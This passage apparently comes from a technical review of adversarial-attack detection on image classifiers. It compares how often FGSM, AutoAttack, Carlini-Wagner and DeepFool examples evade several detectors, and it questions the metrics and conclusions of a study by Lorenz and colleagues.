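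The epsilon at which the most images fool the network undetected varies, because it depends on how small a perturbation can still fool the network. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, AutoAttack still succeeded on 98.4% of images at 0.5/255. With logistic regression on the hidden layers as the detector, the share of images that fooled the network undetected was still rising as epsilon shrank, from 12.7% at 1/255 to 36.4% at 0.5/255. On 32 by 32 pictures of celebrities, which the network sorted by hair colour, the attack's success rate had dropped to 68% at 2/255. With logistic regression on the image as the detector, the undetected share peaked at 43.1%, at 4/255.

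On CIFAR-10, FGSM differs clearly from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on the same measure, while the latter two are about equally hard to detect. The ranges cover the four detectors.

| Attack | Fools the classifier | Fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 0 to 2.2% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0 to 7.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 40.7 to 54.3% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 45.7 to 54.7% |

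The frequency detectors perform at about chance against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but Cennamo and colleagues' signature detector scored about 0.97 against both. The tiny perturbations leave little trace in the frequencies, but the predictions they produce are fragile, and a comparison detector registers this.

The combined share has a weakness too, because it ignores false alarms. A detector that rejected every image would bring it to zero for any attack. Something close to this happened on 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet images, where logistic regression on the image missed only 0.33% of DeepFool's examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial images caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 66.6%, and together these figures imply that only half of its alarms were correct. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the detector was flagging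 nearly everything. Lorenz and colleagues leave the combined share blank in that case. A fairer version would fix the share of clean images that the detector may reject, then count the adversarial images that get through.

Image size also affects how easily fixed-budget attacks are detected. When Lorenz and colleagues went from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 ImageNet images, the share of AutoAttack examples that the image-based random forest missed fell from 11.0% to 4.3%. DeepFool's share fell only from 53.0% to 48.3%. The same L-infinity epsilon allows twice the L2 norm on the larger images, so AutoAttack leaves a larger perturbation to detect, while DeepFool changes an image only enough to reach the decision boundary.

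Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong and that benchmarks based on it may mislead, but their evidence shows only that 8/255 is larger than the attack needs against an undefended network. AutoAttack fooled theirs on 94% of images at 2/255, a quarter of that size. Benchmarks mostly apply 8/255 to networks trained to resist attacks, which still classify many images correctly at that size. Benchmarks also use AutoAttack to test whether any perturbation within the limit can fool the classifier, and the result doesn't depend on how easily a detector would notice that perturbation.
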